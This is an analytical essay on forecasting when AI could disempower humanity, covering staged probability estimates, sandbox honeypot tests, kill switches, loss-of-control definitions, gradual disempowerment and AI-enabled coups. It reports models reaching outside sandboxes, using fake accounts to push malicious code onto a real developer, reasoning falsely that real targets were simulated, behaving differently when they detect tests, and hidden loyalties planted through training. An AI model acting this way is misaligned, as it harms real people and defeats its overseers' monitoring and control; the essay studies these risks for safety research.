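Critics have said the estimate commits the "multiple-stage fallacy", making an event look improbable by dividing it into many steps. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the overall probability. Six steps at 90 percent each multiply to 53 percent, even if the person who chose those numbers would have called the event nearly certain when asked directly.

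People may also estimate the later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. By the fifth premise, Carlsmith is asking about a world in which AI systems have already sought power on a huge scale and governments haven't prevented it. That world probably has more capable AI and weaker institutions than the world of 2021, when he chose his numbers, so a forecaster who kept picturing 2021 would set the later probabilities too low.

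The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. Someone might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system might seek power without qualifying as APS. Carlsmith acknowledges this and says the product of his probabilities is a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for these other routes.

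He also tried the calculation with three premises. He kept 65 percent for building APS systems, then assigned 35 percent to the claim that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and 20 percent to the claim that the dangerous ones then cause an existential catastrophe by disempowering people. The product is 4.6 percent, almost the same as before. He admits that he was already used to the longer version and tried to keep his answers consistent, so this is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't matter.

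The objection is a good reason to check the product of the premises' probabilities against a direct estimate, but it doesn't show that the direct estimate is better. A single number for "AI catastrophe by 2070" doesn't show what has to happen first, and a vivid story can easily seem more likely than its parts. Separate premises also help with milestones, because readers who disagree about capability can change the first number and leave the others alone.

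### What sandbox tests reveal about motive

AI developers now have some evidence about how models behave when they have an opportunity to act improperly. Anthropic's Siren test gives models routine software tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic's researchers deliberately weaken these sandboxes and place something useful outside them.

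*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes a honeypot system with 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait might be a file, a login credential or a simulated internet service. The instructions may stress urgency or tell the model to search for something, but they never ask it to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use what it finds there. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the first so that nothing reaches real systems, and the models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

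The researchers separately count whether a model reaches outside or tries to, whether it uses what it finds, and whether it does so without a reasonable claim to be authorised. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. Their rate of unauthorised use was only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. 杨 reports a rate of 25.8 percent for the earlier Mythos 5 and 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1.

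Anthropic had published different figures two weeks earlier, when it released Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5. The headline rate for similar models can be about 1, 3 or 30 percent, depending on what the researchers count.

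These results are good evidence that motive and capability can move in opposite directions. Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and much less inclined to misuse access left open to it. Anthropic isn't sure why, though it thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox also fell by 68 to 96 percent when researchers described the sandbox and its limits and told models to stop and report if they lacked permission. Such a large drop would be surprising if the models had been determined to get out, and it suggests that many of them were only looking for a way to finish the task.

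Evidence from ordinary use is similar. In a September 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported unsafe actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. These actions were aimed at completing the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in its monitoring.

But a model can cause serious harm by trying to finish a job, without having any independent goal. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's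 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

The model's own explanations were a poor guide to its motives. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. Someone who read only this reasoning might have concluded that the model was making an innocent mistake, but it also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

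Models can also behave well because they recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks Carlsmith's argument into separate claims and lists as a precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 suggest that this condition is becoming easier to meet. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, the model's internal states indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Anthropic hasn't estimated how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they notice tests.

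In terms of the inequality, the sandbox tests mostly measure a small inhibition, the reluctance to use a stray password to finish a routine task. They don't measure how much a model would value control of the world, or how satisfied it is without that control. A system waiting for a better opportunity could also score as well as a harmless one, so none of the sandbox rates is a probability of attempted takeover.

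Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it has gone unnoticed. Having several arguments is sensible because any one of these conditions might be enough to prevent disaster, but the arguments are not independent. A model that could reliably recognise tests might hide both its abilities and its aims, and the first two arguments would then both fail.

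## How defences and deployment conditions move the threshold

Safeguards like those in Anthropic's argument catch a model that misbehaves and also lower its chance of success, so they help determine whether it could disempower humanity at all. That capacity depends on both the AI and the world around it, just as a ship's ability to get through a blockade depends on both the ship and the blockade. A change in either the AI or the world can therefore move AI across the threshold.

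### One system, three answers

Suppose, for illustration, that a new leading AI system appears every year and that forecasters know its chance of taking over, if it tried, against each of three sets of defences. With no special defences, the world has ordinary police, armies and computer security, but nothing designed with AI in mind. Present defences are whatever exists in year 1, including AI companies' monitoring of their own models. The best feasible defences are those that determined governments and companies could build with existing technology.

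| System released in | No special defences | Present defences | Best feasible defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Year 2 | 30% | 9% | 2% |
| Year 3 | 55% | 18% | 5% |
| Year 4 | 75% | 35% | 10% |
| Year 5 | 88% | 55% | 18% |
| Year 6 | 95% | 72% | 30% |

If takeover-capable AI is defined as AI with more than a 25 percent chance of success, it arrives in year 2, 4 or 6, depending on the defences it faces. Forecasters who agreed on every number in the table could therefore publish dates four years apart because they assumed different defences. They could also disagree about whether the system released in year 4 is takeover-capable, since it meets the threshold against present defences but not against the best feasible ones.

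Prepotence is closest to the last column because it assumes that everyone alive agrees to resist, though they might agree too late to build anything. Greenblatt's revised definition, which allows for plausible interventions, falls somewhere between present defences and the best feasible ones.

"Present defences" could also mean the defences that exist when each system appears. If people improved their defences enough to cut the year 5 system's chance from 55 to 20 percent, AI would cross the threshold in year 4, fall back below it in year 5 and perhaps cross it again later. A forecaster would then have to specify which crossing the date refers to. The best feasible defences can change as well, because better AI may help people build better protection. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, the chances in the last column could fall from year to year and never reach 25 percent.

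### Crossing the threshold without a new model

A takeover attempt might have three stages. The system has to escape its developer's control, spread to enough machines or institutions to matter, and survive people's attempts to stop it. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage, as with Carlsmith's premises. The numbers below are again invented, and the model is the same in every row.

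| Conditions | Escapes | Spreads | Survives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 60% | 60% | 18% |
| Weaker security | 80% | 60% | 60% | 29% |
| Wider deployment | 50% | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Greater dependence on AI | 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% |
| All three changes | 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| Stronger security | 25% | 60% | 60% | 9% |

The developer could weaken security by moving the model to a less protected data centre. Banks, hospitals and armies might connect the model to their own systems as it is deployed more widely. People could also come to depend on AI to run the power grid or distribute food, and may then hesitate to switch it off. Any one of these changes would take the model's overall chance of disempowering humanity past 25 percent. Halving its chance of escape halves the overall chance, so people can also push the threshold back without changing the model.

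AI companies already treat access as a source of danger separate from the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets different precautions for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. Once staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. It requires a safety review first and monitors everything its frontier models do in internal use, but at that stage it relies less on isolation and more on the model behaving well.

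*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), the "Loss of Control Playbook" of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bases its advice on a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context means what the system does and where. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less worrying than one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are the access a system has, and permissions are what it is allowed to do with that access. For example, a system might have the technical access to post on a social media site but permission only to read it.

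They concentrate on these conditions because researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or how much of each would be dangerous. A regulator can forbid unnecessary access without settling any of this. But judging which access is safe still requires some idea of what the system can do, since an email account that is harmless when a less capable model uses it may be dangerous when a very persuasive one does. Stix and colleagues also expect the limits to weaken, because companies and governments will want to give more capable systems more access, and future systems might manipulate people into granting it.

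They therefore expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, or could get the access by itself. A loss of control would then require only a catalyst. This could be misalignment, or what they call a pure malfunction, in which a system fails for a reason unrelated to its goals. Early GPT models, for instance, had a bug that made them respond to one odd username by explaining the word "distribute".

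According to Stix and colleagues, most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually end in loss of control, because nobody can rule out a malfunction in advance and every deployment adds another chance of one. Whether this follows depends on how quickly the risk falls. A constant 1 percent risk each year adds up to about an even chance over 69 years. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total could never exceed 2 percent. New systems and new uses keep changing the risk, which is a good reason to doubt that it would fall that quickly, but it doesn't make loss of control inevitable.

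Pure malfunctions also seem much more likely to cause accidents than takeovers. If AI ran a country's power grid, a bug could cause a national blackout. Taking over the world would require a long series of competent actions despite people's efforts to stop it, and a system that had simply broken would be unlikely to manage that.

### How much control has to be lost?

Official documents usually refer to loss of control rather than disempowerment, and their definitions differ widely. Stix and colleagues quote several, including those in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, both developed through long consultations with many experts. As a test case, the table uses a real incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a company's database despite instructions not to change anything.

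| Definition | What has to happen | Must control be hard to regain? | Would the deleted database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | AI acts against its instructions, or meets one of several other conditions | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No | Yes, if read literally |
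| International AI Safety Report (2025) | AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control" | Yes, with "no clear path" back | No |
| Gladstone Action Plan (2024) | AI becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact | Yes | No |

Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters of the EU Code meant to include cases as small as the database. The Code lists loss of control among systemic risks, which must have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely. Even so, people have arguably lost control of an open-weight model, in the Code's sense, as soon as its developer publishes the weights, because nobody can then reliably shut down every copy. They haven't lost control in the Safety Report's sense as long as somebody controls each running copy.

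The Gladstone definition is the closest of the four to prepotence. The Safety Report's definition of loss of control is less demanding than disempowerment. If a self-copying AI system ran on a few thousand badly protected servers and nobody could remove it, it would be outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain control, but humanity could still steer its own future. The same person might therefore forecast a much earlier date for loss of control than for disempowerment.

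Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement by dividing the subject into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can eventually do it, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent, as human extinction would be.

The degrees depend on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm while it is happening, which includes stopping both the AI system and any process it has started. Persistence does not cover how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

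To find out what researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. Four of these were strict, and all four end in human extinction. The other eight were bounded: two failures of critical infrastructure, two engineered pandemics, and one case each of war, cyberattack, economic disruption and human manipulation. In one of the infrastructure scenarios, AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow severely. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.

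The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of about $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues took it from a 2011 American risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. At the top of the scale is $550 trillion. They convert costs to scores with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

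The $1.4 billion boundary scores 62. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71. Extinction, at $550 trillion, would cost about 18,000 times as much as that scenario but scores only 100.

Severity and persistence are useful measures, but the graph of the scenarios doesn't really test them. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both, so each scenario's two scores are identical. The graph therefore can't show a catastrophe stopped within an hour as severe but brief, or a nearly harmless AI system that was impossible to remove as mild but persistent. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and suggest studying such cases. They also infer that small incidents aren't loss of control because none of the 12 scenarios falls below the boundary. That is weak evidence about what the term means, since people who write scenarios naturally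 choose large disasters.

The biggest problem for forecasts of disempowerment is that monetary cost may be the wrong measure. If AI systems took every important decision away from humans and ran the economy well, the economic cost could be zero or even negative. Stix and colleagues explicitly exclude human disempowerment from their scope because it is so uncertain, and they leave open how to measure it when people survive. Their strict category could in principle include disempowerment, since they draw its boundary at existential catastrophe, but none of their 12 scenarios describes such a case.

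### Could people switch it off?

Whether people can stop AI systems depends mostly on where those systems are running, although *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them".

The easiest case is a model running on its developer's own computers. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the software that runs the models checks whether each research job still has permission before producing more output. Once a person or monitoring program marks the job as stopped, the software refuses its next request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room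 breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request by default.

This is good evidence that one company can quickly stop research jobs on its own infrastructure. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but OpenAI's customer services run on a different architecture with separate means of shutting models down. A stolen or escaped copy on someone else's computers would run without needing permission from OpenAI's software. The 35 seconds start after the decision to stop, so they leave out the time needed to notice a problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed in September 2026 and that the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

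Stopping a model is harder if the company running it won't cooperate. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity. A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials could identify. Even then, they would probably have to go through the courts and might have difficulty finding the right machines. Backup generators could also keep the system running, as they did for data centres in two recent cases when the grid connection failed. The paper criticises policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

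That conclusion is about what officials could legally do. In an emergency, a government might send soldiers to a data centre and argue about the law later, or the company might agree to help. Legal obstacles slow defences, which could be decisive against a system that spreads in hours, but people might still be physically able to stop it.

The hardest case is AI that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three responses that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: setting off nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue system.

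A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. Near full strength, the pulse could create about 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy many small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would cut the field strength inside to about a tenth, and the construction of large data centres may protect their equipment well. The pulse from each explosion would exceed 75 percent of full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

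Vermeer thinks attacking the AI with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions could work only if the pulses did enough damage and there were enough suitable weapons and missiles to deliver them. The attack would also have to damage the AI more than it damaged people's ability to fight back, although it would probably wreck power grids that people need. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating, even though the explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war.

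Shutting down the internet would mean interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnecting key equipment. The shutdown would probably be incomplete because the internet has so many alternative routes, and it would badly disrupt essential services. Vermeer considers specialised AI, such as "hunter/killer" programs, a more precise but speculative option. These programs might fail against a sophisticated opponent, or people might lose control of them too.

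He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments need to plan together before a crisis. Governments might also need time to work out what is happening. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing senior American security officials found they had to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

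Vermeer's pessimism applies only to a late stage. He assumes that the AI is or will soon be spread around the world, is closely connected to important systems and can survive without human maintenance, so it already has much of what a takeover would require. He deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as isolating networks or cutting power to data centres, and says they are probably critical to an overall strategy. How well the best feasible defences work therefore depends heavily on when people use them. A government might have an excellent chance of stopping a system while it was in three known buildings, but almost none a month later.

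Another approach is to protect the likely targets of an AI attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post, discusses a RAND proposal for protecting American infrastructure even against a superintelligence. If that worked, it would stop attacks by an AI system, whether the system was pursuing its own goals or obeying a hostile government or a company trying to seize power. Publishing a model's weights would no longer threaten humanity's survival. But the defenders would have to protect every system whose loss could be decisive from an attacker that might be much better than they are at finding flaws. Hardening could greatly raise the threshold for a takeover without making one impossible.

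### Should a definition include the world around the AI?

Some forecasters would like an AI milestone whose result changes only when AI changes. Earthquake magnitude works this way because it is based on the energy released, whether the earthquake strikes a desert or a city. The number of people killed also depends on where they live and how well they built their houses.

A context-free milestone would make systems comparable across years. Suppose a 2027 model has a 20 percent chance of taking over the world of its time, and a 2029 model has a 10 percent chance in its own. The later model might be weaker, or governments might have greatly improved their defences. Judging both models against the same world would separate these explanations. Evaluators would also not have to predict what parliaments and armies will do, which they are probably worse at than testing software. And a developer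 could not declare its model incapable of takeover because it trusted its own safeguards, which could later fail.

Any test of the capacity to disempower humanity has to assume a world in which the AI acts. A context-free definition has to choose a reference world and keep it fixed, but the further AI progresses, the less that world will resemble the real one. A later system judged against the world of 2025 would have few robots to take over and few institutions that depended on AI, even if both were everywhere by the time people built it. It would also face no defensive AI better than the models of 2025. The test might underestimate or overestimate the system's real capacity, and nobody would know by how much. Greenblatt's original assumption that nobody else has powerful AI set a reference world, and it made almost any AI look dangerous given enough time.

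A context-dependent definition is closer to the risk people care about, because a takeover would have to succeed under real-world conditions. It also takes defences into account. If protecting data centres makes a takeover impossible for another three years, a fixed milestone doesn't reflect that important change. Ajeya Cotra has defended a deployment-dependent target for a different milestone, self-sufficient AI.

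A forecast of when AI will cross the threshold depends on politics as well as technology, and may affect the politics. If a forecaster predicted that AI would cross it in 2029 and alarmed governments strengthened their defences enough to prevent that, the prediction would be wrong because people had believed it, and critics could call it a false alarm. Predicting what would happen under stated defences avoids this problem, since new defences wouldn't make that prediction false.

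The context-dependent version is better for judging how much danger people are in, provided the forecaster states which defences and how much deployment it assumes. A second estimate against a fixed world would show how much people's safety depends on the defences. In the invented example, the year 4 system has a 35 percent chance of taking over against present defences, which would rise to 75 percent if those defences failed.

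## Power lost gradually, or taken by people using AI

Monitoring, security and shutdown defend against an AI system that tries to seize power, but they would help much less if people lost power without any AI system trying to take it. People might gradually hand over their work and decisions to AI, or a few people might use obedient AI to take power from everyone else. In either case, it is less clear whose capacity to disempower humanity should define the milestone.

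### Societies that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could permanently lose their influence without a takeover attempt. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is a coauthor.

They start with two reasons why governments, economies and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the systems can't function without people. Companies need workers, whose wages let them buy what companies make. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers to spread it, which limits how much it can harm them.

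AI could remove that need. Companies that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to those that didn't, and governments would fear falling behind rival countries. Each decision to replace people with AI might make sense for whoever made it. But workers replaced by AI can't threaten to strike, and a government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If machines do the policing, the government also has less to fear from protests. People could therefore lose influence even if every AI system did what its operators asked.

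The best historical evidence that governments listen less to people they don't need comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. This evidence is reasonable, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so there is no example of a government that needs nobody.

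A government might try to make up for lost wages by taxing AI companies and giving every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies would also use their new wealth to shift laws and public opinion in favor of further automation.

People could lose power without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the world. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Suppose people direct 99 percent of an economy, and that part grows by 3 percent a year, while AI systems direct the rest, which grows by 20 percent a year.

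| Year | Size of the human-directed part (start = 1) | Its share of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 96% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 82% |
| 30 | 2.4 | 50% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 18% |

After 40 years, people direct more than three times as much wealth as they did at the start, but this is less than a fifth of the economy, and no single year stands out as the one in which they lost control.

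### Is there a capability to watch for?

AI's abilities could stay the same throughout those 40 years, since only how much of the economy it directs has to change. Kulveit and colleagues say that humanity could lose power without any single transformative advance, and they list the tipping points of that loss as an open research question.

Their argument does imply a minimum capability. AI has to be a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of the roles that give people influence. This threshold is close to the survey milestone of machines that can do every occupation. That milestone is a poor guide to when AI could win a fight, because a model could meet it without being exceptional at hacking or designing weapons. But building such AI doesn't reduce people's influence until they adopt it. The capacity to disempower people therefore belongs to a whole economy and its institutions,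 and testing a model in a laboratory would not measure it.

Economic statistics could also be falsely reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by the work of economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wages would look good until shortly before the collapse. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These indicators mostly measure how much people depend on AI, rather than what it can do.

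Most of this path would fall short of prepotence, even though a whole economy of AI systems can count as one system. Prepotence requires that people could not stop a transformation even if they all agreed to, but in this argument people fail to stop it mainly because they don't agree. For a long time they could still strike, or elect governments that restricted AI. The economy would become prepotent only when agreement was no longer enough, for instance because automated police could suppress any resistance. Even then, it might not satisfy the impact clause if AI left the Earth much as it was. Humanity could therefore lose most of its influence decades before prepotent AI arrived, or even if it never arrived.

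A gradual loss of power could also make a takeover easier. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors says this is a large part of the reason for studying gradual loss. An AI system that already ran the power grid and the police would have much less left to seize.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt, large-scale event causes it, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household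 devices attack power grids, surveillance is almost everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. A modest shock, possibly unrelated to AI, could then bring society down.

This collapse differs from the future that worries Kulveit and colleagues, in which civilisation may keep growing richer while humans lose control of it. A collapse might also destroy the AI systems, leaving humanity disempowered and nobody in power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, with no single agent causing a single defining event. A forecaster would have to date the point at which society became too fragile to survive a shock. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to set that threshold, which she thinks would require historical precedents, expert judgement and continual monitoring.

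Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation at length. But in Kasirzadeh's account resistance provokes more surveillance, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account it mostly fails.

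Jedlička is right that people also react to what they expect. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise lead people to restrict it long before it had displaced them, or start a conflict that did more damage than AI had done. Extending the current trend in adoption is therefore a weak basis for a date.

### Would AI warn people in time?

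Greenblatt doubts that humans would lose power gradually if developers could cheaply build AI that reliably served the people it worked for. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people would ask such AI what was likely to happen. If it told them that some way of running a company or country would leave them powerless, they would choose another. They might not need to cooperate, because shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power and would use AI to protect it.

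One of the paper's authors replied that people can see where a race is heading and still have too much to lose by stopping. Another disputed that AI would serve individuals at all, since organisations deploy most AI, and even prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them. This author imagined an AI adviser telling someone that only massive government reform would keep people in power. The adviser then says it can't help with that, because its overseers are on the government's side, and offers mental health advice instead.

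People may also ignore good advice. A commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't create wisdom from nothing. If half the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race, but the other half think the idea is stupid, the race would continue. Another participant argued that competition would leave no time for advice, since an organisation that waited days for humans to deliberate would lose to one whose AI could simulate the meeting in seconds. Greenblatt answered that people could let loyal AI make decisions for them and still keep their power.

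The replies give good reasons to doubt that advice would protect most people. They are less convincing against Greenblatt's narrower claim that *some* humans would stay in power. Somebody would own the AI companies and want to spend the profits, and a sceptical commenter found no plausible explanation in the paper of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. If AI did serve its owners, power would be more likely to end up with a small group of humans than with none. Forecasts can combine these outcomes. One participant's single estimate of about 40 percent covered gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy.

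*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over what happens. This seems right as long as people can take the decisions back. The post also argues that people would have more time to respond than in a takeover or a coup. But extra time helps only if people still have enough influence to use it, and the researchers in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* want preparation to begin now.

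### Seizing power without other people's help

If AI reliably obeyed its users, a few of them could use it to seize power. *AI-enabled coups* summarises a 2025 report by Forethought, a research organisation, on this danger. Like the argument for gradual disempowerment, the report starts from the fact that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. AI that could replace them would remove this check on power. According to the report, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and they could succeed even in established democracies.

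A head of state could press the army to adopt robots and drones that put the leader's orders above the law. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to one person and have each generation build that loyalty into the next, until the armed forces were using models that had it. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to design weapons or hack into the army's robots. The plotters might not need to control much of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

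In the report's fictional example, the US government puts Nathan Reeves in charge of a national AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces the project's researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it make all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers find nothing, and the military deploys the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

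Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, so secret loyalties are technically possible. It is much less certain that such a loyalty would survive many generations of training and a determined search by people outside the project. A head of state who openly demanded personal loyalty from military AI would not need to hide that loyalty from testers, but would give opponents more warning.

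### Could a coup become possible first?

AI might be able to help a person seize power before it could seize power for itself. A president already commands an army, and the head of an AI company controls the computers that run its models. A model helping either of them would not have to escape, earn money or persuade anyone to give it access, and it would need no ambitions of its own. The same model could be enough for a president to seize power but nearly useless to a student who tried, so anyone who dates this threshold has to specify who is using the AI.

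The report is mainly about seizing one country, which is easier than seizing the world and would not by itself disempower humanity. But in *AI-enabled coups*, one of the report's authors adds that someone who wanted to seize the whole world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country led in AI.

A human-led coup, unlike an AI takeover, also requires the AI to obey. Suppose a model would have a 10 percent chance of taking over by itself, and a president with its full cooperation would have a 40 percent chance. If the threshold is 25 percent, only the president is above it. Now suppose a later model would have a 30 percent chance alone and would raise the president's chance to 45 percent with its full cooperation, but is only 50 percent likely to obey an illegal order. If refusal ends the plot, the president's chance is 0.5 × 45, or 22.5 percent, so only the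 AI is above the threshold.

If AI systems were certain to obey, they could not become capable of taking over alone before people could use them to seize power, because anyone who commanded such a system could tell it to take over on their behalf. Training AI to refuse illegal orders can therefore delay when people could use it to seize power, but does not change its ability to take over for itself.

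A coup leader would also give AI an excellent opportunity to take over. The leader would have to trust it with weapons and could have only a few people check it, since most people would oppose the plot. Commenters on *AI-enabled coups* discuss a case in which AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, but keep a human leader for a while because that is convenient in international politics. The leader believes he or she is in charge. In that case, people who had forecast a human takeover and people who had forecast an AI takeover could both claim to be right, unless their forecasts specified who must hold power and for how long.

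### When many AI systems count as one actor

Thousands of drones can act as one army under a coup leader because they all obey the same person. AI systems acting for themselves would need some other reason to act together. Carlsmith distinguishes between one agent with a decisive advantage and several that hold it jointly. The distinction identifies who would have to cooperate, but those agents might still be unwilling to.

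Copies of the same model don't necessarily act as one. They have little reason to compete if they all aim for the same outcome for the world, but their goals conflict if each seeks power for itself or its user. Models from rival companies could act as one if they would all keep to a shared plan. For dating a takeover, willingness to carry out such a plan matters more than having the same weights or maker.

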